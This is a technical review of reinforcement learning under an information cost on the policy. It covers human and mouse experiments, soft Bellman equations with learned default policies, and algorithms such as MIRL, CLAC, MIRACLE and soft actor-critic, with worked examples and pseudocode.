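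Adding a new action can bring back a dropped one. In another of Matějka and McKay's examples, action 1 gives a reward only in an unlikely state and action 2 gives a moderate reward in both states, so the agent ignores the state and always takes action 2. They then add an action 3 that gives a large reward in the likely state and an equally large loss in the unlikely one. Checking the state is now worthwhile, and an agent that checks it has reason to take action 1 in the unlikely state.

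### Tests in people

If people act under this limit, then when they make mistakes, they should favour the actions they take most often. An agent that uses ordinary softmax choice, with probabilities proportional to exp(r(s,a)/λ), would split its mistakes evenly between equally bad actions. Lai and Gershman tested these predictions on 200 people recruited online, in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*. Participants saw one of three images on each trial and learned by trial and error which of three keys was most likely to earn a reward.

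One of their tasks closely resembles the two-state example. In one condition all three images were equally common, and in the other a single image made up 60% of trials. When people made a mistake on a rare image, they favoured the key that was right for the common image over another key with the same chance of reward. This preference was small, at 0.25 and 0.15 standard deviations for the two rare images, and was absent when the images were equally common. People also earned more in the unequal condition, with no detectable change in policy information. The theory predicts this too, but people had three times as much practice on the common image, which could also have raised their reward.

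The preference was stronger in a task where two of the images each had two keys that were always rewarded, one of which also worked for all the other images. People preferred this shared key by about 0.3 standard deviations. In a third task, Lai and Gershman cut the response time limit from two seconds to one. Policy information fell, and people wrongly pressed the common key more often, but they did not make more of the corresponding mistakes with a less common key.

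These results are evidence against the study's two rival models, ordinary softmax learning and a model that combines reinforcement learning with working memory. They are weaker evidence against a simple habit of repeating familiar key presses, because such a habit would also favour the common key and might well get stronger when people are hurried.

Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025), in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, asked how people decide how much information to use. In theory, a person could have a fixed budget of bits, a constant penalty per bit, or a penalty per bit that rises as they use more. Participants in four experiments again matched images to keys, this time after training. In the first three, the correct key was rewarded 75% of the time and any other key 25%. Images were equally common and each had its own correct key, so these experiments do not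 test the bias towards frequent actions, which the paper presents as part of the theory.

The researchers assumed that people choose their policy information I to maximise

(V(I) − cost(I)) / (response time(I) + wait between trials)

where V(I) is the reward on the frontier. They modelled response time as rising in a straight line with I, on the idea that the brain reads out a code for the action at a constant number of bits per second. A short wait then favours quick, cruder answers, because each second spent thinking takes up a larger share of the trial. In the fourth experiment every trial lasted 1.5 seconds regardless of how fast people answered, so time dropped out of the calculation.

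The table shows each experiment's design and how well three versions of the cost predicted people's policy information. Higher scores are better, but scores can only be compared within a row.

| Experiment | People | What varied | No cost | Linear cost | Quadratic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | Wait between trials (0, 0.5 or 2 seconds) | −403.7 | 133.9 | 161.8 |
| 2 | 99 | Number of images (2, 4 or 6) | −417.6 | −141.6 | −104.8 |
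| 3 | 153 | Number of images (2, 6 or 7) | −862.0 | −256.3 | −222.4 |
| 4 | 119 | Larger reward for a right answer (0.025 or 2.5 cents) | −520.4 | −276.1 | −149.3 |

People used more information when the wait was longer, there were more images or the reward was higher. A fixed budget that people always use up does not easily explain this. They also consistently used less information than would have maximised their reward per second, which is why the model without a mental cost does so badly. Liu and colleagues also found no ceiling, since policy information was still rising between six and seven images.

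The quadratic cost, θ₁I + θ₂I², fitted better than the linear one in every experiment. The marginal cost under it, θ₁ + 2θ₂I per nat, rises as people use more information. The formula for the best policy keeps the same form, but as Matějka and McKay note, λ becomes the marginal cost of information at the point the person chooses. When the stakes go up, someone with a rising marginal cost will add less information than someone with a constant one.

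The evidence for some kind of cost is much stronger than the evidence for its shape. The researchers registered their behavioural predictions in advance but added the cost models afterwards, and they compared only two shapes. The quadratic model has its largest advantage in the fourth experiment, but that result depends on an assumption about the low-reward condition. A right answer there earned at most a thousandth of a cent more than a wrong one, so a rational agent with any real mental cost should have ignored the images, but people did not. To fit the models, the researchers assumed that being right in this condition was worth 75% as much to people as in the high-reward condition. The other three experiments do not rely on this assumption, and they favour the quadratic model by smaller margins.

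Similar behaviour appears when people plan several steps ahead. In *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort*, models with this kind of policy explained participants' choices best. The fitted λ rose as the environment became less predictable, meaning that people simplified their policies when comparing options carefully was less likely to help.

### Tests in mice

In *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, Gershman and the neuroscientist Armin Lak looked for the same trade-off in mice and for signs of it in the brain. They reanalysed 55 sessions from five mice. On each trial, a striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to report the side. Fainter patterns made the task harder. A correct answer earned water, twice as much on one side as on the other, and the side with the larger reward changed between blocks of trials.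 The analysis treated the nine stimuli as states.

The median session fell only 3.1% short of the frontier, but agents with the wrong default can come just as close. In the two-state example, the agent with the uniform default earns 0.953 out of a possible 0.976, a shortfall of 2.4%. When the actions are interchangeable in advance, as when each is right equally often, the best default is uniform and ordinary softmax choice lies exactly on the frontier.

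In a more specific test, the mice leaned towards the side they chose more often, especially when the pattern was faint, and the model fitted much worse without the marginal action distribution. But the researchers estimated that distribution from the same choices they were modelling, so the term would also improve the fit if a mouse favoured one side for an unrelated reason.

The brain data concern dopamine neurons, whose brief bursts of activity resemble the prediction errors of reinforcement learning, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. If the brain penalises policy information while it learns, the error signal should have the penalty taken out of it:

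δ = r − V − log [π(a|s)/P(a)]

Here r is the reward received and V is the reward expected, in units that make λ equal to 1. The dopamine response to an outcome should therefore be weaker after a choice that is much more likely in the current state than it is overall. Gershman and Lak found this pattern between 0.3 and 0.8 seconds after the outcome. The response rose with the amount of water and fell with both the expected reward and the information cost, and the two decreases were about equally clear.

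The cost was correlated with the outcome (r = 0.53), so some of its apparent effect could have come from the water itself. Removing the cost from the regression made the fit clearly worse, which suggests it has its own effect. But the cost could also improve the fit without affecting dopamine. Within a session, both the cost and the expected reward depend only on the stimulus and the choice. If dopamine responds to expected reward along a curve and the regression fits a straight line, the cost could account for the difference.

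The mouse's choices tended to depend more on reward in sessions where dopamine responded more strongly to reward size, with a modest correlation of 0.33. The 2024 preprint stated that policy information suppresses the dopamine response and "thereby" makes behaviour less sensitive to outcomes. The abstract of the version published in 2025 reports only the correlation. Recordings from five mice cannot establish the causal claim without an experiment that changes the dopamine signal directly.

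## Soft values when decisions follow one another

When decisions follow one another, an action changes which state comes next, so its value includes later rewards and information penalties. With a fixed default action distribution, the solution for a single decision carries over almost unchanged. A learned default makes the problem much harder, because the penalty in each state depends on what the agent does in all the other states and how often it visits them.

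### The soft Bellman equations

The soft value V(s) is the expected future reward from state s after subtracting the information penalty at every step. Suppose the agent already has the best soft value for every state it might reach next. Taking action a in state s, and acting optimally afterwards, is then worth

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

where the expectation is over the next state s′. In state s, the agent still has to choose the probabilities π(a|s) that maximise

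Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) − λ Σ π(a|s) log [π(a|s)/ρ(a)]

This is the single-decision problem with Q(s,a) in place of the reward, so it has the same solution:

V(s) = λ log Σ ρ(a) exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

π(a|s) = ρ(a) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

Grau-Moya and colleagues give these equations for any fixed default, and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning uses them with a uniform default. The soft version of the Bellman equation replaces the maximum of Q(s,a) over actions with the logarithm of a weighted sum. Rearranging the policy gives λ log [π(a|s)/ρ(a)] = Q(s,a) − V(s). The penalty for an action therefore equals its advantage over the state's soft value, so all actions have the same value once the penalty is subtracted.

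Value iteration solves the equations by starting from any guess at V and repeatedly applying them to every state. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the resulting values of Q differ by at most γd, and so do the new soft values. The equations therefore have exactly one solution, and value iteration converges to it from any starting guess. With γ = 0.9, any initial error falls below 1% of its original size after 44 rounds.

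Suppose an agent is in a corridor, ten cells from the goal. It can move forward or wait, and either action gives a reward of −1. The task ends at the goal, so discounting is unnecessary. With a 50/50 default policy, each cell of distance from the goal adds −λ log(2e^(1/λ) − 1) to the soft value.

| λ | Soft value at the start | Chance of moving forward | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
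| Approaching 0 | −10 | 100% | 10 |
| 0.1 | −10.69 | Over 99.9% | 10.0 |
| 1 | −14.90 | 81.6% | 12.3 |
| 10 | −19.09 | 54.8% | 18.3 |
| Growing without bound | −20 | 50% | 20 |

At λ = 1, the soft value of −14.90 consists of −12.3 for the steps and −2.6 for the information penalty. A soft value is therefore a poor forecast of reward. In this corridor, a learned default would put all its probability on moving forward, so the penalty would vanish and the agent would take ten steps at any λ.

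### Very small and very large penalties

As λ approaches zero, the soft value approaches the ordinary maximum, provided the default gives every action nonzero probability. The gap is at most λ log(1/ρ_min)/(1 − γ), where ρ_min is the default's smallest probability. With four equally likely actions, γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, this bound is 1.39.

As λ grows with a fixed default, the penalty for departing from the default eventually outweighs the gain in reward, and V(s) approaches the value of following the default, such as the −20 in the table. If the default is learned, the agent can still choose its overall mix of actions, so it ends up with the best policy that ignores the state.

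Leibfried and Grau-Moya compared the two limits in a 16-by-16 grid with the goal in the bottom left corner. The agent could move in four directions or stay put, and it lost 1 per step and earned 9 at the goal. At large λ, the soft values were those of a random walk under a uniform default and those of the best state-independent policy under a learned default.

In a single decision, the best state-independent policy can always be a single action. *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) notes that in the zero-information limit, the default may concentrate on the action with the highest average worth. In a sequence of decisions, the best state-independent policy often has to mix actions. In the 16-by-16 grid, an agent that always goes left gets stuck against the wall from most starting cells, so it has to mix left and down.

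*Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Fox, 2016) gives a simpler case with two states and two actions. Each action leads to its own state, and the agent earns 1 whenever it switches states. An agent that ignores the state, taking one action with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, switches 2p(1 − p) of the time. If it always takes the same action, it earns nothing after the first step. It does best by choosing between the actions with a coin flip, which earns an average of 0.5 per step.

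In the switching task, policies have higher entropy under a very tight limit and become greedier as the limit loosens, which fits Arumugam and colleagues' description of such policies. The description does not hold in general, because the policy with zero information in the ten-step corridor is deterministic.

### Why the states no longer separate

A learned default is the policy averaged over states, ρ(a) = Σ p(s)π(a|s), where p(s) is the chosen distribution of states. The update for one state therefore depends on the new policy in all the other states, as well as on the values of the states that might come next. Ordinary value iteration uses only those values, so it can update each state separately.

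Leibfried and Grau-Moya deal with this by temporarily fixing both the value estimates V and the state distribution p(s). Every Q(s,a) is then a known number, and the alternating updates from the single-decision case apply. Their theorem says that over M rounds, the average shortfall from the best possible score is at most

(λ/M) Σ p(s) max_a log [1/π₀(a|s)]

where π₀ is the starting policy and the score is the soft value averaged over p(s). Starting from a uniform policy over N actions, the bound is λ log N/M. With five actions, λ = 1 and 100 rounds, it is 0.016. The score never falls from one round to the next, so the last round is at least as good as the average.

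In the proof, the shortfall in each round is at most λ times an expected log-ratio between the new policy and the old one. Adding these log-ratios over all rounds cancels every term except those for the first and last policies. The total shortfall over M rounds therefore stays below a constant that doesn't depend on M, and the average shrinks as 1/M.

The full algorithm puts these rounds inside value iteration. It finds the best policy and default for the current V, uses them to compute a new V, and repeats. The theorem covers only the inner loop. Leibfried and Grau-Moya say that the standard tools for proving convergence do not apply straightforwardly to the outer loop, although it converged in their grid. Tishby and Polani reported that their related algorithm converged to a unique policy for every finite 1/λ they tried, but they left a proof for later.

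A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose two states are equally likely, action A is right in state 1 and action B in state 2, the right action is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and λ = 10. The best default is 50/50, and each state has a soft value of 0.51. If the estimated value of some later state then rises so that A in state 1 is worth 1.1, the best default jumps to 95% A. The soft value of state 1 rises to 1.05, and that of state 2 drops to 0.05.

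With γ = 0.9, raising one estimate by 0.11 moved two others by about 0.5 in opposite directions. Under a fixed default, neither could have fallen or moved by more than 0.1. The argument that errors shrink by a factor of γ in each round therefore fails. Value iteration may still converge in practice, but proving convergence would require a different argument.

The algorithm keeps p(s) fixed throughout, although a real agent's policy determines which states it visits. The algorithm does not check that those visits match p(s), so even a complete proof for it would not rule out a mismatch.

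### Which states count, and for how much

Researchers use three main choices of p(s): a fixed distribution, discounted frequencies and stationary frequencies.

Tishby and Polani use a fixed, uniform distribution over all states. This is convenient, but it penalises behaviour in states that the agent never visits. For example, suppose an agent with the earlier policy of going left in room A and right in room B never leaves room B. A uniform p(s) gives a default of 50/50 and a penalty of 1 bit per step, although the agent always goes right. Leibfried and Grau-Moya use a fixed distribution in their theory but reject it for simulated robots, where some combinations of state variables are inadmissible.

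Discounted frequencies weight a visit at time t by γᵗ, which matches the discounted objective. Fox points out that discounting is equivalent to ending the task with probability 1 − γ after each step, so a discounted task effectively lasts about 1/(1 − γ) steps, and its early steps matter a lot.

Stationary frequencies are long-run frequencies that, once reached, stay the same from one step to the next. Under these frequencies, an agent that unlocks a door on its first step and then does the same job forever has a policy information of 0 bits. With discounted frequencies and γ = 0.9, the locked door accounts for a tenth of the total weight, and the policy information is 0.469 bits. With γ = 0.99 it is 0.081 bits. Discounted policy information approaches the stationary value as γ approaches 1.

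A policy can have more than one set of stationary frequencies. For example, an agent that goes left in A and right in B never leaves the room it starts in. Fox avoids such cases by considering only policies that eventually settle into a single group of connected states.

### Habits that are hard to leave

Once the policy determines the state frequencies, the problem can have several local optima. Tishby and Polani note that mutual information is convex in the policy when the state frequencies are fixed, and concave in the state frequencies when the policy is fixed. Convexity helps an agent minimising a penalty, because every local minimum is also a global one. Concavity can leave the agent stuck at a worse local minimum, as in the two-room example, where an agent that gradually shifts its time from one room to the other has to pass through mixtures with a higher penalty.

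Suppose an agent starts in room A, with γ = 0.9. In A, going left earns 1 and keeps the agent there, while going right earns nothing and takes it to room B. In B, going right earns 1.2 and keeps the agent there, while going left earns nothing and takes it back to A. Always going left has a return of 10, and always going right has 10.8. Neither policy uses any information about the state, so always going right is best at every λ.

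For each default in the table, the soft Bellman equations at λ = 0.5 give the best policy and its penalised return from room A. The last column shows the discounted frequency with which that policy moves right, and this frequency becomes the next default.

| Default probability of right | Best penalised return | Next default probability of right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 9.49 | 0.004 |
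| 0.3 | 8.35 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 8.13 | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 9.26 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 10.33 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 10.80 | 1 |

An agent that starts with a 50/50 default learns to go right. One that starts with a 30% default probability of going right learns to go left and keeps this worse habit. Because it rarely goes right, going right incurs a large penalty. Visiting room B is not worthwhile because the agent would incur that penalty at every step it stayed there. Each update improves the agent's penalised return, but the updates converge to the nearest local maximum. A smaller λ narrows the range of starting defaults that lead to the worse habit but does not eliminate it.

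Solving the soft Bellman equations is guaranteed to give the best policy for any given default, so the only difficulty is choosing the default. When there are only a few actions, a designer can avoid the trap by trying a range of defaults and keeping the best. With two actions, this means searching over a single number, but the search becomes impractical as the number of actions grows.

Fox calls the general problem "sequential rate-distortion". Each step is a rate-distortion problem in which the source is the state frequencies, calculated forwards from earlier steps, and the distortion is the loss from each action, calculated backwards from later steps. Unlike ordinary planning, the problem needs both calculations even when the agent sees the whole state. If the default is fixed, it needs only the backward one.

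In general, alternating between these calculations guarantees only a local optimum. Fox reports finding much better local optima in a related setting, where actions have costs but do not affect the world, by starting with a heavy information penalty and then reducing it in steps, using each solution as the starting point for the next.

The best policy may also vary over time. In Fox's version of the switching task, the agent cannot see which state it is in, so any fixed policy earns at most 0.5 per step. Alternating between left and right earns 1 per step, but the agent then needs a clock. Fox argues that leaving the clock unpenalised would be cheating, and adds the information between the time and the action to the penalty. When λ is above 1 per nat, the best policy is to choose left or right by a coin flip. Below that, the best policy tends to alternate, and does so more reliably as λ falls.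 The coin flip still solves the equations, but it is unstable because the slightest bias moves the algorithm towards alternation.

In a second example, a robot carries items along a corridor, with noisy sensors for its position and load. As λ falls, its best policy changes from an unchanging one to a two-step cycle and then a four-step cycle, in which it eventually unloads on schedule even if its sensors indicate that it is empty-handed. Both examples show that an algorithm restricted to unchanging policies can miss the best solution. Because the agents in them cannot fully observe their state, the examples do not show that an agent with full observation would need a cycle.

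Some special cases are easier to solve. For linear dynamics with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, Fox reduces the problem to a sequence of semidefinite programs, a well-understood type of convex optimisation.

A general convergence proof for value iteration with a learned default still appears to be missing. *On Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets* (2026) interprets the alternating updates as a kind of gradient ascent on the default, but for a single decision. *Rollout-Based Approximate Dynamic Programming for MDPs with Information-Theoretic Constraints* (2025) treats sequences of decisions. It minimises information subject to a limit on the expected cost at each step, describes the problem as nonconvex, and uses approximate methods.

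### Counting information across time

Adding up the policy information of each decision over a run can count the same fact many times. Suppose a corridor has 16 cells, the agent starts in cell 8, and a coin flip puts the goal in cell 1 or cell 15. The state consists of the agent's cell and the goal's location. The agent walks seven steps towards the goal. Each action reveals which side the goal is on, so each carries 1 bit and the total is 7 bits, even though the whole sequence reveals only the 1 bit from the coin flip.

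Other measures treat this repetition differently:

| Measure | Total in this example, bits |
|---|---|
| I(S;A), added up over seven steps | 7 |
| Information between the goal's location and the whole sequence of actions | 1 |
| Tishby and Polani's information-to-go, over the six steps after the first | 36 |
| Directed information, over the six steps after the first | 0 |

Tishby and Polani's information-to-go adds two terms for each future step:

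log [p(s′|s,a)/p̂(s′)] + log [π(a′|s′)/π̂(a′)]

Here p̂ is a prior distribution over states, assumed to be uniform, and π̂ is the average policy under that prior. In the example, the action term is 1 bit per step. The other term measures how far the environment's response departs from the prior. With a uniform prior over 32 states, a move to a known cell adds 5 bits, for a total of 6 bits per step.

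With a uniform prior over N states, the environment term averages log N minus the entropy of the next state, so it is largest when an action's outcome is certain. Between two actions with equal reward, this penalty favours the one with the less predictable outcome, which a designer might not want. If every transition is deterministic, the term is the same for every action, so it does not affect the best policy over a fixed number of steps.

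Directed information, in the form used by Tiomkin and Tishby (2017), in *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value*, counts only what the new state adds to the previous state and action:

I(S′;A′|S,A) = E log [π(a′|s′)/p(a′|s,a)]

In a deterministic world, the previous state and action determine the new state, so this quantity is zero however closely the agent responds to its surroundings. It equals a KL penalty whose default policy depends on the previous state and action. Limiting it restricts how the agent reacts to unpredictable events but does not restrict planned behaviour.

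The decomposition of the KL penalty shows that the best default here is the policy averaged over the possible next states. Tiomkin and Tishby's published solution uses a uniform default instead, which gives the maximum-entropy reinforcement learning policy. Their maze experiment is therefore probably better evidence about a uniform default than about directed information. In a maze of 625 cells, the agent took a path through a narrow door at λ = 20 and a longer path that avoided the door at λ = 200. Its actions were more random at the larger λ, so it did better on a route where mistakes did less harm.

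Fox's sequential rate-distortion problem averages the per-step rate over the long run. For an agent without memory, the rate is the information between each observation and the action that follows. This measure would leave out information that an agent stores in memory and acts on later. Fox prevents this by treating memory as part of the agent's surroundings, so reading it counts as an observation and writing to it counts as an action. If an agent with two memory states uses them to alternate in the switching task, its rate is 1 bit per step, the same as for an agent that sees the state and always switches.

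## Algorithms that learn under the limit

The methods so far use known rewards and transition probabilities. A learning agent knows neither, and must estimate action values, the default action distribution and sometimes the penalty weight from experience while its policy keeps changing. Four algorithms do this with a mutual-information penalty: MIRL (Grau-Moya and colleagues), MIRACLE (Leibfried and Grau-Moya), CLAC (Malloy and colleagues) and MI-SARSA (Wu and Sims).

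| Algorithm | Actions | Estimate of the default | Penalty weight λ | Choice of action in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRL | Discrete | Running average of the policy | Varies on a schedule | Usually the most probable action |
| CLAC | Continuous | Gaussian with a running mean and variance | Fixed, or adjusted to reach a target C | Random draw from the policy |
| MIRACLE | Continuous | Neural network trained on stored actions | Fixed | Random draw from the policy |
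| MI-SARSA | Discrete | Running frequency of each action | Fixed | Random draw from the policy |

CLAC and MIRACLE both modify an existing algorithm called soft actor-critic.

### Soft actor-critic

Soft actor-critic is a standard algorithm for maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with continuous actions, such as motor positions. In the version that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) describe in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, it has four main parts:

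- The actor is a neural network that represents the policy. It takes in a state and typically outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian (a bell curve), from which the agent draws its action.
- Two critics are networks that each estimate the action value Q(s,a). The algorithm uses the lower of the two estimates, because an actor that seeks out high values tends to find actions that a single critic overrates.
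- A slow-moving copy of each critic supplies the values of later states, which keeps the critics from chasing their own latest changes.
- The replay buffer stores past transitions, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The agent trains on random batches from it, so it can learn from the same experience many times.

For each stored transition, the agent draws a fresh action a′ for the next state s′ and moves both critics towards the target

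y = r + γ[Q̄(s′,a′) − λ log π(a′|s′)]

where Q̄ is the lower value from the two slow copies. The term −λ log π(a′|s′) is the entropy bonus, which is larger for less probable actions and so favours random behaviour. The actor then changes to reduce the average of

λ log π(a|s) − Q(s,a)

over stored states, with new actions drawn from the current policy. To make this loss easy to minimise, the actor computes each action as its mean plus its standard deviation times random noise. The critic's gradient then gives the direction in which to shift the mean and standard deviation.

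### Adding the default

An information penalty requires one change. Wherever −log π(a|s) appears, the algorithm uses log ρ(a) − log π(a|s) instead. The critic target becomes

y = r + γ[Q̄(s′,a′) + λ(log ρ(a′) − log π(a′|s′))]

and the actor loss becomes

λ(log π(a|s) − log ρ(a)) − Q(s,a)

With a Gaussian default of mean m and variance v, the new term adds λ(a − m)²/2v to the actor loss, plus a constant. This pulls every action towards the agent's average action, and the pull is stronger when the agent's actions have varied less.

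The full procedure, with an optional last step for reaching a target C, is as follows:

```
start with actor π, critics Q1 and Q2, slow copies of both critics,
           default ρ, penalty weight λ and an empty replay buffer

repeat:
    draw a from π(·|s), observe r and s′, store (s, a, r, s′)
    update ρ
    draw a batch of transitions (s, a, r, s′) from the buffer

    for each transition, draw a′ from π(·|s′) and set
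        y = r + γ [Q̄(s′,a′) + λ (log ρ(a′) − log π(a′|s′))]
        (y = r if the task ended)
    change Q1 and Q2 to reduce (Q(s,a) − y)²

    for each stored s, draw a new action b from π(·|s)
    change π to reduce λ (log π(b|s) − log ρ(b)) − min(Q1, Q2)(s,b)

    move the slow copies a little towards Q1 and Q2
    optional: λ ← max(0, λ + η [average of log π(b|s) − log ρ(b), minus C])
    continue from s′
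```

CLAC and MIRACLE follow this outline, except that they train an extra network for the soft value V(s). Haarnoja and colleagues also used one in their original algorithm but later found it unnecessary.

With a uniform default, log ρ(a) is a constant, and soft actor-critic leaves it out. This makes no difference in a task that never ends, but in one that can end early, it changes how much the agent gains by keeping the task going. For a robot with eight motors, each taking values between −1 and 1, the constant has magnitude 8 log 2, or about 5.5 nats per step. At λ = 0.1, soft actor-critic therefore gives the robot about 0.55 more reward per step than a KL penalty with a uniform default would. A comparison between soft actor-critic and CLAC or MIRACLE can reflect this difference as well as the effect of learning the default.

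MIRL doesn't need an actor because, with a limited number of discrete actions, it can compute the policy directly from the action values, as π(a|s) ∝ ρ(a) exp(Q(s,a)/λ). It can also use the exact soft value in its target. MI-SARSA keeps a table of action values and has no replay buffer.

### Estimating the default

MIRL updates its default at every step with the policy's probabilities in the current state:

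ρ(a) ← (1 − η)ρ(a) + ηπ(a|s)

A running average like this has a memory of roughly 1/η steps. Grau-Moya and colleagues used an η of 0.002 in their grid worlds, for a memory of about 500 steps. For their Atari games, the main text lists η as 5 × 10⁻⁵ but the appendix lists it as 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the memory was about either 20,000 or 500,000 steps. If the policy stays fixed, the average settles around the true marginal. Grau-Moya and colleagues think existing theory for systems that learn at two speeds would be enough to prove that MIRL converges when it uses a table of values, but they leave the proof for later.

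MI-SARSA instead multiplies all the probabilities by 1 − η, then adds η to the probability of the action the agent took. This gives the same result on average but is noisier. For an action the agent takes 10% of the time, with η = 0.01, the estimate typically varies by about 0.02 either way.

MI-SARSA updates the default before it computes the penalty, so the action just taken has a default probability of at least η, however rare it is. The penalty therefore never exceeds log(1/η), which is 4.6 nats at η = 0.01.

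Continuous actions are harder because the agent can't keep a separate probability for each one. CLAC assumes that the default is a Gaussian and tracks its mean m and variance v. If the policy in the current state has mean μ and variance σ², the updates, in simplified form, are

v ← (1 − η)v + ησ² + η(1 − η)(μ − m)²

m ← (1 − η)m + ημ

The last term in the first line accounts for how the agent's average action varies between states. In the published pseudocode, m and v both start at zero, which can make the first penalties very large. With η = 0.01 and an initial policy of mean 0 and variance 1, the default's variance after one step is 0.01, and the average penalty is about 47 nats. Starting the default at the policy's initial mean and variance would avoid this.

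Matching the mean and variance gives the best single Gaussian, but the true marginal is a mixture of the policies in all the states. Suppose a car steers around −1 in half the states and around +1 in the other half, with a standard deviation of 0.1. An action reveals only which half the state is in, so the policy information is 1 bit. The fitted Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 1.01, which puts much of its probability in the gap between the two peaks, where the car almost never steers. As a result, the average penalty is 3.3 bits instead of 1.

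The error also grows as the car steers more precisely. Halving the standard deviation to 0.05 leaves the policy information at 1 bit but raises CLAC's penalty to 4.3 bits. Soft actor-critic's penalty also rises by one bit with each halving. In a case like this, CLAC therefore penalises precision much as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning does, even though precision does not make the actions depend more on the state.

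MIRACLE is designed to allow more complicated defaults. A neural network takes random noise u and outputs a Gaussian over actions, and the default is the average of these Gaussians over many values of u. This average could in principle represent the car's two peaks. Leibfried and Grau-Moya estimate it from 20 samples of noise and train the network by maximum likelihood to map noise to stored actions.

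This training may not produce a mixture. If the noise paired with each stored action is unrelated to it, the network can't use the noise to predict the action. The network then does best by ignoring the noise and outputting the same Gaussian every time, so MIRACLE would have much the same default as CLAC. Maximising the likelihood of each action after averaging over the noise would avoid this problem. Leibfried and Grau-Moya also tried a variational autoencoder, which infers suitable noise for each action, but it performed worse.

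### Which states and actions enter the average

Even a perfectly flexible default can be wrong if it averages over the wrong data, and any error in it makes the average penalty exceed the policy information.

One source of error in MIRL is that it ignores the discount weights. The agent in the earlier example unlocks a door on its first step and then does the same job for the rest of the run. With γ = 0.9, unlocking should have a default probability of 0.1, but if each run lasts 1,000 steps, an equal-weight average gives it 0.001. This triples the penalty for unlocking from 3.3 to 10.0 bits and raises the discounted average penalty from 0.47 to 1.00 bits per step.

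MIRACLE has a different problem, because it learns its default from stored actions, some of which come from older versions of the policy. Suppose an agent first chose left and right at random and now always goes right. If half its stored actions date from the random period, the default gives right a probability of 0.75. The penalty is then 0.29 nats per step, although the agent's policy information is zero. Leibfried and Grau-Moya acknowledge that MIRACLE favours actions close to past ones. They limit how far the default lags behind the policy by training it from a separate buffer of 1,000 to 50,000 actions, depending on the task, while the main buffer holds a million transitions.

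CLAC updates its default with the current policy's output at each new step, so the default lags behind the policy only because it is a running average. But CLAC computes the penalty on states from the replay buffer, and their mix may differ from that of the recent states used for the default. An alternative would be to compute the default by running the current actor on states from the buffer. The default and the penalty would then use the same states and policy, although the agent might no longer visit those states in the same proportions.

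### Fixed and scheduled penalty weights

The simplest choice is a fixed λ. Malloy and colleagues searched for the best value in each task and used 0.2 for a four-legged walker, 0.5 for a chain of states and 2.0 for a double pendulum. Leibfried and Grau-Moya multiplied all rewards by 10 in every task, which is equivalent to λ = 0.1. Wu and Sims trained separate agents with values from 0 to 5. These values aren't directly comparable across tasks because the rewards differ in scale.

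MIRL instead changes λ during training. At first, the action values are unreliable, so a large λ keeps the agent close to its default. In the grid worlds, 1/λ rises by 0.001 with each step. After 250,000 steps, λ is 0.004, and an advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds of an action by e²⁵. By then the agent is practically an ordinary Q-learner, so its final policy is not capacity-limited. Grau-Moya and colleagues intended this, because they wanted the penalty to improve learning without constraining the final policy.

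For Atari games, the schedule sets 1/λ to a running average of the inverse of the critic's loss, so λ is large when the critic's errors are large. In these games, λ usually levels off instead of approaching zero. Grau-Moya and colleagues argue that λ should be judged relative to the size of the rewards, and show that the highest action value divided by λ rises or stays high in most games. This does not establish that the penalty is negligible, because the policy depends on the differences between action values, which can be small even when all the values are large.

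MIRL's action selection also breaks the link between λ and the policy information, because MIRL usually takes the most probable action instead of drawing from the policy. When it explores, it draws from the default. In the earlier task where state 1 occurs 90% of the time, the best policy at λ = 1/3 carries 0.194 bits. That policy picks the right action in the rare state 55% of the time, so an agent that always took the most probable action would be right in both states and use the full 0.469 bits. At λ = 0.4, the best policy carries 0.082 bits, but the most probable action is A in both states, so the same agent would use no information.

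Testing can introduce the same mismatch. Haarnoja and colleagues evaluate soft actor-critic using the actor's mean action, without the noise. If researchers tested a capacity-limited agent this way, its actions could carry much more information about the state than its limit allows.

### Adjusting the weight to reach a target

A designer who wants a particular limit C can let the algorithm find λ. Haarnoja and colleagues do this for entropy by setting a minimum average entropy and adjusting the weight on the entropy bonus, raising it when the policy is not random enough and lowering it when it is too random. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (2023) describes the same two-way adjustment.

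For an information limit, the first step is to write the constrained problem with λ as a multiplier:

minimise over λ ≥ 0, maximise over π: E[return] − λ(I(S;A) − C)

If the policy uses more than C, a larger λ lowers this expression, and if it uses less, a smaller λ does. The part that contains λ is

J(λ) = λ(C − I(S;A)) = E[λ(log ρ(a) − log π(a|s)) + λC]

Its slope with respect to λ is C − I(S;A). A small step downhill, with learning rate η, gives

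λ ← max(0, λ + η[I(S;A) − C])

In practice, the agent replaces I(S;A) with the average of log π(a|s) − log ρ(a) over a batch.

In the four-state task from earlier, suppose the limit is 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. At λ = 1, the best policy carries only 0.12 nats, so the update lowers λ. At λ = 0.2, it carries 1.27 nats, so the update raises λ. The update leaves λ unchanged at about 0.39, where the best policy carries exactly 1 bit.

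Malloy and colleagues set out to derive this update for CLAC, but the formula they print has the same policy term twice:

J(λ) = E[λ(log π(a|s) − log π(a|s)) + λC]

The first of these should be log ρ(a). As printed, the two terms cancel and leave λC, whose slope in λ is C, so the weight would fall by ηC at every update regardless of what the agent did. With C = 1 nat and a learning rate of 0.0003, it would drop from 0.5 to zero in about 1,700 updates. Without a floor at zero, it would then become negative and reward the agent for making its actions depend on the state. Malloy and colleagues list fixed weights for all their experiments, so the mistake should not affect their results.

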